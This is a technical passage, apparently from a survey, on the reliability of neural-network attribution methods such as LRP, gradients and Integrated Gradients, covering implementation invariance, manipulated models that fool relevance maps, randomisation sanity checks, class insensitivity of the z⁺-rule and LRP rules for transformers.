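Sundararajan and colleagues require that functionally equivalent networks, those with equal outputs for all inputs, get identical maps. They call this requirement implementation invariance. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already argued that a network's function alone should determine the attribution.

The gradient has this property because of the chain rule. Backpropagation multiplies the layers' derivatives, and the product equals the derivative of the output with respect to the input, whatever the intermediate layers are.

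LRP also multiplies local factors, but under most rules these are not derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues describe them as ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. It does hold along a single chain of neurons, because the intermediate differences cancel, but it fails where several neurons feed into one and the rule divides the relevance among them. LRP-0 avoids this problem on ReLU networks, where its factors reduce to derivatives. The ε-rule does not, because scaling a layer's activations up and the next layer's weights down by the same factor changes the effect of ε but not the output.

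Invariance matters because large networks usually have more parameters than their function needs, so different sets of weights can compute the same function. Which of these sets training reaches may depend on the random starting weights, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for the map to vary with the set reached. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that a map that varies in this way may reflect unimportant parts of the model's structure instead of its decision surface.

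LRP's dependence on implementation also affects scores outside the layers that differ. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) attaches two equivalent networks to the same graph network, and the difference in their LRP scores carries through to the edges of the input graph. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* suggests that attention layers may have a similar dependence.

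### An equivalent VGG network with a wrong map

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and passed each one separately through the convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG19. Each photograph had its own classification layers, with no connections from the other three, so any relevance outside the top-left photograph must be wrong when explaining that photograph's output. LRP, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients each put almost all the relevance in the correct photograph.

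Rao and colleagues then inserted an extra linear layer before the classification layers. Most of its neurons copy the features of the top-left photograph. Two more neurons each sum all the features of the other three photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. Their contributions cancel in the next layer, so the output stays the same for every input.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer originally receives contributions of 3 and −1 from its own photograph, and the features of the other three photographs add up to 97. In the new network, the contributions are 3, −1, 97 and −97, which still add up to 2. The table shows the net share of this neuron's relevance that goes to the other three photographs, which cannot affect the output.

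| Rule | Original network | Equivalent network |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0% | 0% |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 0% | 90% |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1, repaired | 0% | 95% |
| z⁺-rule | 0% | 97% |

The z⁺-rule gives the positive neuron some of the relevance that would otherwise go to the real evidence, and gives the negative neuron none. The γ-rule has the same weakness for any γ above zero if the cancelling pair is large enough. In the VGG19 network, the z⁺-rule sent nearly all the relevance to the disconnected photographs.

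The pair would cancel under the ε-rule. Composites often use that rule in the classification layers, so this change alters the map only if the z⁺-rule applies there. Merging the extra layer with the next one would also restore the original network and its map. However, two ReLU neurons that compute the same positive sum and have opposite outgoing weights have the same effect, and merging linear layers does not remove them.

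Trained networks are unlikely to contain such a pair by chance, and the z⁺-rule performs well on ordinary networks. In a related test where all four photographs could influence the output, a combination of LRP rules that used the z⁺-rule in most convolutional layers localized relevance better than any other method Rao and colleagues tested.

### Describing the computation instead of the function

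Some researchers consider this dependence an acceptable drawback. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* points out that LRP explains a prediction through messages passed between neurons, which depend on the network's structure by design. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats the use of internal structure as the defining feature of propagation methods.

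Two models with the same function can work differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two hypothetical systems that answer every question in modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) correctly and with equal confidence. The first stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, so changing one answer need not affect the rest. The second applies a single rule, so changing the rule affects many answers at once. A method with implementation invariance must give both systems the same map, so it cannot help tell them apart.

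This argument justifies a difference between maps only if each map describes its own network correctly. In the altered VGG19, one neuron collects features from the other three photographs and another cancels them. The z⁺-rule shows the first neuron's effect but omits the second's, so its map misrepresents both the network's computation and the function it computes. LRP-0 includes both effects, which sum to zero.

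The map's dependence on the network's internal structure is therefore acceptable to someone who studies how a network works inside, provided that the propagation rule accounts for negative contributions. It doesn't help someone who only wants to know which pixels affected the output, and it may mislead them.

Canonization, which converts equivalent networks to one standard form before LRP is applied, is a partial remedy because it only removes differences that someone has anticipated. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) merges batch normalisation into the nearest convolutional or fully connected layer. This is harder in DenseNets, where a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* solves this by replacing the ReLU with a step before normalisation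 that clips each activation at the value normalisation would turn into zero. The normalisation can then merge with the convolution. Canonization was generally beneficial for all the architectures the paper tested, though the size of the effect depended on the quality measure.

### A constant shift of the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested a related change in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The weights stayed the same, and each shifted digit produced the same activations and output as the original digit did in the first network. The two networks are not strictly functionally equivalent, because they expect different inputs.

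Kindermans and colleagues argue that the map should not change when the predictions stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance. They also tried a shift in a checkerboard pattern, which changes some pixels more than others.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient×input | Different | Different |
| LRP-0 | Different | Different |
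| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Same map | Different |
| Pattern attribution | Same map | Same map |

Guided backpropagation also passes because, like the gradient, it depends only on the weights and on which neurons are active. SmoothGrad averages maps from another method, and it passes if and only if that method does.

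The two-layer network from the earlier sections shows why gradient×input fails. Subtracting 1 from both features changes the input from (1, 2) to (0, 1), and a bias of 2 in each hidden neuron compensates for the shift. The gradient is still (−1, 3) and the score is still 5, but gradient×input changes from (−1, 6) to (0, 3). The biases account for the remaining 2 points of the score.

Gradient×input and LRP-0 give no relevance to pixels whose value is zero. The shift changes these from the black pixels to the white ones, which on MNIST moves the relevance from the strokes of the digit to the background. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem when its baseline moves with the data. The black baseline sets every pixel to the lowest value in the dataset, so it moves with a uniform shift but not with a checkerboard shift.

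Kindermans and colleagues tested LRP with a reference point of zero, but their result does not carry over to every LRP rule. The zᴮ-rule gives the same shares of relevance as before if the user shifts each pixel's limits along with that pixel. A composite with the zᴮ-rule in the first layer then passes the test.

In a last experiment, Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit, limiting it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared under gradient×input, LRP-0 and both versions of Integrated Gradients, but not under pattern attribution, which estimates its reference point from the data. Normalising the data to undo the shift would also have prevented the cat from appearing. A person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but could easily miss a similar distortion in a model for sound or text.

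### Retraining a network to change its maps

Implementation invariance does not keep attributions stable once the function itself changes. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 further to change their attribution maps while keeping their classifications correct. Unlike an attack on a single image, this affects the maps of images the network has never seen.

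The model changes were meant to alter the map in four ways. Two of these, top-k and centre of mass, have the same aims as Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks on single images. The third, location, moves the relevance to a fixed region, such as the frame of the image. The fourth, active, swaps the maps of two classes, African elephant and fire engine, in images that contain both.

Heo and colleagues targeted LRP and Grad-CAM, a method that weights the activation maps of a late convolutional layer by their gradients to produce a coarse heatmap. For LRP, they used a composite of the ε-rule and the αβ-rule. They mostly changed the relevance at the last convolutional layer or block, which was easier than changing it at the pixels.

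Accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, and top-five accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. The next table shows how often the first three kinds of change succeeded on 10,000 validation images when the retraining targeted LRP. The rows for Grad-CAM and the gradient show whether the change carried over to those methods.

| Change sought | Map measured | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
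|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 0.8% | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| Location | Gradient | 66.8% | 81.1% | 88.2% |
| Top-k | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 31.5% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Top-k | Gradient | 9.8% | 19.3% | 66.7% |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 49.9% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| Centre of mass | Gradient | 15.4% | 50.3% | 28.8% |

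Changes aimed at LRP often carried over to the other methods, though unevenly. Retraining that targeted Grad-CAM succeeded in 67% to almost 100% of cases but usually had little effect on LRP. The exception was the centre-of-mass change on VGG19, which also succeeded on 66% of LRP maps. Swapping the two classes under LRP worked for about 95% of images on VGG19, about a third on ResNet50 and none on DenseNet121.

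The figures depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues set separately for each kind of change. For the location change on DenseNet121, the success rate on gradient maps was about 90% whether the retraining targeted LRP or Grad-CAM, so those maps may have been close to the threshold anyway. The table also can't be used to rank LRP against the gradient, because none of these networks was retrained to target the gradient.

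In a separate attempt on VGG19, Heo and colleagues had to accept a loss of around 10% of top-five accuracy to make SmoothGrad maps look convincingly altered. Averaging gradients over many nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, therefore seems to make maps harder to alter by retraining too.

Heo and colleagues used a removal test to check whether retraining had changed which pixels the network used, which could have made the new map correct. They ran it on one DenseNet121, retrained with the top-k change against Grad-CAM. Removing pixels in the order of the original map affected the original and retrained networks almost equally, while the order of the new map did worse than a random order on both. The retrained network therefore still relied on much the same pixels, and its new map was wrong. Heo and colleagues conclude from a different test, which adds noise to the weights, that such changes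 are hard to detect, but their removal test would have detected this one.

### Freedom away from the data

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why retraining can change a map so much. As in the argument about Bayesian networks, training determines how the output changes along the data manifold, the thin surface on which realistic images lie, but not off it. Test images also lie on this surface, and far more directions lead off it than along it.

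Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans using gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient map reveals the discrimination because its value for gender is much larger than its value for income. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The gradient map for gender, income and taxes changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now looks irrelevant. LRP-0 equals gradient×input in this model and changes the same way.

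A removal test would not reveal that this model's new map is misleading. Setting taxes to zero without changing income changes the score enormously, which seems to confirm the map, but no such applicant exists, and the model scores real applicants exactly as before.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version for inputs with D features on a surface of d dimensions. For any target map, there is another classifier with the same outputs on the whole surface whose map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most

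d/D

if all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the proof, the map matches the target exactly in the D − d directions off the surface, and the squared error in each of the other d directions is at most 1. For the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, with 784 pixels and an estimated 30 dimensions, the limit is 0.038. This still permits a typical error of about 0.2, so the theorem alone does not guarantee a convincing forgery. It also proves that a suitable function exists, not that training will find it.

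The theorem covers the gradient, gradient×input and the ε-rule, which the proof treats as equal to gradient×input on ReLU networks. The experiments also included LRP with the z⁺-rule and the zᴮ-rule. Anders and colleagues retrained networks so that every image received a map in the shape of the number 42. The altered maps reached a structural similarity of about 0.8 with this target, including on test images. The accuracies hardly changed:

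| Retrained to change | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 98.97% | 94.72% | 92.47% |
| Gradient map | 98.84% | 94.58% | 91.77% |
| Gradient×input | 98.96% | 94.48% | 91.53% |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.95% | 94.65% | 91.62% |
| LRP | 98.95% | 94.68% | 92.08% |

LRP offered no protection. On CIFAR-10, changing its maps even cost slightly less accuracy than changing those of the gradient methods.

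### Projecting the map onto the data

The explanation suggests defending the map by keeping only the part that points along the data surface. If two classifiers agree everywhere on the surface, their gradients can differ only in directions off it, so their projected gradient maps are identical. In the loan example, both models have the projected map (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), and gender dominates again.

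For images, Anders and colleagues had to estimate the surface. They used each image's nearest neighbours for MNIST and FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10 the neighbours were too different from the image, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. After projection, the maps of the original and retrained networks looked similar again. They were also less noisy, because projection removes the parts of the gradient that point off the surface, which training leaves more or less random. Projected maps were much harder to change, even when the retraining targeted them directly. But the computation for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and ImageNet would require much more.

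Projection also hides how the model behaves on unusual inputs, which matters to anyone worried about attacks or faulty data. The guarantee does not cover the z⁺-rule, although projection helped in the experiments. Rao and colleagues' altered VGG19 computes the same function as the original on and off the data surface, but its z⁺ maps are very different, so off-surface behaviour cannot explain the difference.

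## Whether a stable relevance map still depends on the model

Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers makes its predictions useless, so its attribution maps should change too. Maps from the z⁺-rule can stay almost the same when only the upper layers' weights are randomized, and they can be almost identical for different classes. Part of their stability may therefore come from depending little on the layers that distinguish between classes.

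### Replacing the weights from the top down

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, first replace the weights of the output layer with random ones and recompute the map. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until all the weights are random. At each step they compare the new map with the original, using measures such as structural similarity and the rank correlation of the pixel scores.

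On the image classifier Inception v3, the gradient map and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation showed no change.

With gradient×input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a photographed bird stayed visible in the maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers. The maps' rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost immediately when the scores kept their signs, but not when the researchers used absolute values. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image shows through even when the gradient is random, especially if most pixels are zero. The same is true of LRP-0 on ReLU networks.

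In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Gradient maps from these networks differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images very similar to some attribution maps, so a map's plausible appearance is poor evidence that it explains the model.

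The study did not test the z⁺-rule, but *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) did, on VGG-16, along with other methods that modify the backward pass. Maps from the z⁺-rule kept a structural similarity close to 1 with the originals even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation also failed this test, though Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the earlier code that had kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were random.

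They also left the weights unchanged and explained each photograph twice, once for its true class and once for a random class. The methods that had failed the first test produced almost identical maps for both classes, again with a similarity close to 1. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same, and a tiny difference appeared only after subtracting one from the other.

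### Why z⁺ maps barely differ between classes

The value bounds for LRP came from writing each layer's relevance shares as a matrix, with one column for each neuron in the layer above. Under the z⁺-rule, no share is negative and every column sums to one.

Take three layers with two neurons each and these columns:

- upper layer: (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8)
- middle layer: (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6)
- lower layer: (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6)

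Suppose that the first class gets all its relevance from the first top neuron and the second class from the second.

| Relevance | First class | Second class | Difference in the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| After the upper layer | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| After the middle layer | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 |
| After the lower layer | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.06 |

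The maps for the two classes are nearly the same at the bottom of the network, even though the classes have nothing in common at the top. This happens because each layer mixes the two entries, and a weighted average of two columns always lies between them. If each of ten layers shrank the difference to 0.4 times its size, about 0.0001 of it would remain.

For larger layers, the corresponding factor is

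δ = ½ · max ‖zⱼ − zₖ‖₁ over all pairs of columns zⱼ and zₖ

If two classes start with the same total relevance, the difference between their relevance distributions after passing through the layer is at most δ times as large as before. Under the z⁺-rule, δ is never above 1, and it is below 1 if every pair of upper neurons has at least one input that contributes positively to both.

Sixt and colleagues prove the limiting case geometrically. The columns of the first matrix have no negative entries, so they span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix forms new columns inside that cone, and each further multiplication narrows it. In the limit, every column is a multiple of a single vector, so the product has rank one. The resulting map then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and the top layers can change only its scale or sign.

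The theorem assumes an infinite sequence of matrices that approaches a limit. In that limit, no column can be all zeros, and every two columns must share a row where both are non-zero. Fully connected layers meet the second condition, but convolutions may not, because neurons far apart in the image have no inputs in common. In that case, relevance converges first at each position and more slowly across the image. A real network also has finitely many layers, so the theorem predicts a tendency whose strength has to be measured.

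The remaining pattern still depends on the image, because the activations the image produces determine how relevance is shared. The z⁺ maps therefore differ between photographs, even if they don't differ between classes in the same photograph.

Convergence also makes a map more stable. If noise switches neurons on or off in the upper layers, it changes the relevance they pass down, and the lower layers shrink this change just as they shrink the difference between classes. This may be why the αβ-rule in *Playing the network backward* had both the most stable maps and the weakest response to random weights.

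### Which rules converge

To measure convergence directly, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors and passed both down through the network. They computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. In convolutional layers, they compared the vectors separately at each image position.

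| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| z⁺-rule | Among the fastest to converge; median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Converges, to a similarity of at least 0.99 |
| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Converges considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| LRP-0 | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

The αβ-rule can converge despite its negative shares because each column still sums to one. If two neurons have similar positive shares and similar negative shares, their columns are similar too. Raising α and β magnifies the remaining differences between columns. A layer is certain to shrink the difference between classes if δ is below 1/(α + β) for the positive shares and also for the negative shares. This threshold is 1/3 for α = 2 and β = 1, but only 1/9 for α = 5 and β = 4. Large enough values of α and β prevent convergence, but Sixt and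 colleagues found that the maps then became rather noisy.

LRP-0 has no such limit, because its shares can be far above one or below zero. A layer can therefore enlarge the difference between two classes. On ReLU networks, the product of LRP-0's matrices amounts to the gradient multiplied by the input, and the gradient does not converge to a single direction.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. For example, negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, the method converged. This is good evidence for their explanation because they changed only the part of DeepLIFT that is important in their theory.

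These results agree with Gibaru and Nyiri's comparison of the two most likely classes on VGG-16, in which LRP-0 separated the classes better than the z⁺-rule and the repaired αβ-rule did.

### Composite rules and contrastive scores

Sixt and colleagues also tested composite schemes that used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule, with α = 1 or α = 2, in the convolutional layers.

Randomising the top weights of VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, changed the maps. Relevance vectors stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to converge only in the convolutional layers. The top layers could therefore shift relevance from one region of the image to another, but they could not change which details were highlighted within a region. Shifting relevance between regions is still useful, and it is consistent with how well a similar composite localised in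 Rao and colleagues' four-photograph test.

ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid. A few 3 × 3 convolutions connect almost the whole grid, so relevance from different regions mixes before it reaches the finer layers. In ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the image.

Contrastive methods compare classes explicitly. Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes combined, scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive part. In the three-layer example, subtracting the second class's map from the first gives (0.06, −0.06). This shows which input favours the first class, but the subtraction discards most of the relevance and magnifies a small remainder.

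Another variant, contrastive excitation backpropagation, subtracts a term based on negative weights in the final layer only. Sixt and colleagues agree that this makes maps more sensitive to the class, but the layers below still use non-negative shares. Adding more fully connected layers would therefore make the maps insensitive again.

### Problems with the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights become random. Several of them helped to develop LRP. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than gradient methods in the randomisation test but clearly better in removal tests. The removal tests used three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each photograph with blurred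 copies. They report a similar advantage for LRP on MSCOCO, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object.

Noise is one cause of the disagreement. Structural similarity depends on the covariance between two maps, which is zero when the maps are independent noise. A method that returns random scores therefore gets an almost perfect result. Rank correlation and squared error have the same weakness.

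If the underlying patterns of two gradient maps have a correlation of 0.8, but three quarters of the variance in each map is unrelated noise, the measured correlation is 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2. This low correlation makes the map seem to depend strongly on the weights, although its underlying pattern changed little.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. In their VGG-16 experiment, uniform areas such as a lake and a lawn had little relevance before and after randomisation, and the outline of a fish remained visible.

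Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose that every activation in group L is at least K times as large as every activation in group S. A neuron above them has random normal weights with a mean of zero, and group L contributes a positive amount to it. The probability that group S contributes at least as much is no more than

(1/π) · arctan(√(|S|/|L|) / K)

where |S| and |L| are the sizes of the groups. For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. If group S has 100 times as many members, it rises to 25%. The result applies to a single neuron, so it does not give the overall similarity between two maps.

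Residual connections preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer in ResNet-34 and found that the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, and that the LRP map hardly changed. They then passed relevance through each branch separately. The part from the residual connection was almost unchanged, while the smaller part from the randomised layer had changed a lot. Since the network's output was still correlated with the original, a completely different map would have misrepresented the network.

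The test's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to recognise only one of them. On these tasks, the maps from both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. The test is less informative on a photograph with a single object, because a random network may respond to the same object.

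These objections make the randomisation test less reliable for ranking attribution methods, and Binder and colleagues recommend using it only to check whether random weights have any effect on the map. The objections do not refute the evidence on class insensitivity, because the comparison of two classes and the measurement with random relevance vectors both keep the trained weights. Maps of two classes should share some structure because they share the lower layers, but LRP-0 uses the same layers and its maps still differ between classes.

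### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the randomisation test to reduce the influence of noise. The smooth version of the test averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before making the comparison. It also starts randomising at the lowest layer, so that the random weights disrupt the activations in all layers above.

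Averaging made gradient maps much more similar before and after randomisation, as Binder and colleagues would expect. Results for the z⁺-rule hardly changed. But the largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains part of the original ranking, but averaging removed only about a tenth of the gap.

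The efficient version compares the trained network with a fully random one. It sorts the scores in a map into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures its relative increase:

(ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network)) / ξ(trained network)

A positive value means that the map became more complex. The rankings changed considerably, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient methods. All the methods showed some change, so all of them passed if the test is treated as yes-or-no. However, none produced maps with entropy close to that of a random map, and none was best on every task.

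Hedström and colleagues also measured the tests' reliability by checking whether their results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74, a modest improvement. In some settings, LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a random map on the efficient version.

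The efficient test also cannot detect whether two classes have the same map, because a histogram records how often each score occurs but not where. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial image classification, uses it alongside a test that measures the structural similarity between the maps of the true class and another class. The two tests detect different failures, but the second still gives better scores to noisy maps.

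### Maps that resemble the input

Rank-one convergence does not explain why insensitive maps look clear or do well in removal tests. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a common cause for all three observations. They define the alignment between a map R and an input x as the cosine similarity

α(R, x) = ⟨R, x⟩ / (‖R‖ · ‖x‖)

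This α has nothing to do with the αβ-rule.

The argument starts with a random network with one hidden layer, where a ReLU neuron is active only if its weight vector points roughly the same way as the input x. The gradient adds up the active neurons' weight vectors after multiplying them by positive and negative factors, so they largely cancel. If a method keeps only the positive factors, as guided backpropagation does, the components along x add up while those perpendicular to x average out, and the sum points almost exactly along x.

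Zheng and colleagues prove this for many neurons whose random weights have no preferred direction. They also prove that, when the weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, relevance aligned with a layer's activations becomes better aligned with that layer's input than random relevance does. Alignment can therefore build up from layer to layer in a deep network.

They checked this on VGG-16 by replacing the gradient's backward rule with the z⁺-rule or guided backpropagation in more and more layers. Alignment with the image rose each time. It was higher with random weights than with trained weights, whose vectors are less perpendicular and differ more in length. With trained weights, much of the background disappeared and the outlines of the object remained.

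The theory accounts for each of the observations:

- The maps look clear because they resemble the image, which people can interpret.
- They change little when the upper weights become random, because random weights still produce alignment.
- They do well in removal tests because high-scored pixels activate many neurons, so removing them disrupts the prediction.

The theory fits the z⁺-rule only approximately, because it treats the rule as a gradient that uses only positive weights and ignores the normalisation of the shares. Zheng and colleagues justify this omission by noting that people rescale maps before viewing them. But the normalisation multiplies each neuron's relevance by a different factor, zⱼ/Pⱼ, which makes relevance fade near a kink, so rescaling the finished map does not undo it.

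Zheng and colleagues also present two experiments against the rival explanations. In the first, they removed most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against rank-one convergence, which they say would leave the maps unchanged. But Sixt and colleagues' theorem requires overlapping columns, and removing most connections can destroy this overlap. In convolutional layers, relevance also converges more slowly across the image than at each position, so confining relevance to a few positions could remove parts of the map.

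In the second experiment, the backward pass started from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its positive activations. From the higher layers, both produced the same map. This counts against the idea that large activations alone preserve the map, but rank-one convergence also predicts it, since different starting vectors lead to the same result. The stronger argument for alignment is that guided backpropagation behaves like the z⁺-rule even though its matrices contain negative entries.

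### How far the charge holds for each rule

When every layer uses the z⁺-rule, the relevance map still depends on the model, because the trained weights determine which neurons are active and how the lower layers divide relevance. But the map contains almost no information about why the network chose one class over another. Removal tests on photographs of a single object rarely reveal this, because the same pixels support most of the plausible classes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this is why the problem went unnoticed, and that it may matter little in some uses, such as locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans where the whole brain is affected.

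*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* found LRP maps far more stable than gradient maps, but it produced those LRP maps with the z⁺-rule and the zᴮ-rule. Neither rule allows negative shares, so the maps probably gain some of their stability by losing information about the class.

A moderate γ behaves differently because it keeps some negative shares. In the lower layer of the two-layer network from the earlier sections, the first neuron, h₁, gives a third of its relevance to x₁ under all the rules below, while the share h₂ gives to x₁ depends on γ. The distance between these two shares is the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks a difference between two classes.

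| Rule | Share of h₂'s relevance that goes to x₁ | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (γ = 0) | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| γ-rule, γ = 10 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| z⁺-rule (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In this layer, differences between classes grow if γ is below about 1.7 and shrink if it is above. The threshold depends on how strongly contributions cancel, so it will vary between neurons and networks. Sixt and colleagues did not measure the γ-rule, and the removal tests in which large γ does well cannot show whether its maps still depend on the model. With a γ of 1000, the γ-rule is close enough to the z⁺-rule on most ReLU networks that it should have the same problem.

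Whether a composite's relevance map still reflects the model depends on the architecture and on where the non-negative shares begin. In a network like VGG-16, a composite can show which region supports a class, but its fine detail may be the same for every class. In a network like ResNet-50, even the region it highlights may be unreliable if the z⁺-rule covers all the convolutions. Using a small γ in the upper convolutions should delay convergence, but it also brings back some of the gradient's noise.

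Users can check whether a relevance map depends on the class being explained by computing another map of the same image for the second most likely class, which takes one more backward pass. If the two maps are nearly identical, they may still show which parts of the image activated the network, but they don't explain why the first class scored higher than the second.

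## Relevance and gradients in transformers

CP-LRP and AttnLRP add rules for the operations in transformers that LRP-0 does not cover. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also passes relevance back through them. Both usually find the important parts of an input better than gradients do, but most tests have measured faithfulness rather than stability.

### What attention and normalisation compute

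A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or square patches in an image, and represents each token by a vector. Attention layers let the tokens exchange information. From each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The match score zᵢ measures how well one token's query fits the key of token i, and is a scaled product of the two. The softmax then turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one:

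Aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

An attention head outputs the weighted average of the values, Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the vectors at a similar scale throughout the network.

LRP-0 assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs using weights that stay fixed after training. Attention weights depend on the input, so it may make sense to assign them relevance of their own. The softmax is not a weighted sum, and it gives every token a positive weight even if all the match scores are zero.

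Gradient×input equals LRP-0 on ReLU networks, but *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that it violates conservation in two places in a transformer.

The first is layer normalisation. Doubling the vector (3, 1) gives (6, 2), but both become (1, −1) after normalisation. Because the output ignores the overall size of the vector, the gradient×input scores of its entries cancel. If the layer adds a small constant c to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, the fraction of relevance that remains is

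c / (c + variance)

With c = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, this is about one millionth.

The second is attention, which causes the problem by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. For a product a·b, the derivative with respect to a is b, so gradient×input assigns the full score a·b to a. It assigns the same score to b, which doubles the total relevance. In a complete attention layer, the error depends on how strongly the match scores vary together with the tokens' contents. Ali and colleagues expect them to vary together because the layer computes the match scores from those contents.

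One study compared the sum of the scores with the network's output on two trained transformers. On the transformer that classified handwritten digits, the gradient×input sums were almost anticorrelated with the output. The CP-LRP sums followed the output closely, with small deviations that probably came from biases.

### CP-LRP

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as if they were fixed weights in a linear layer. Each token's value then receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

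R(vᵢ) = (Aᵢvᵢ / Σₖ Aₖvₖ) · R(output)

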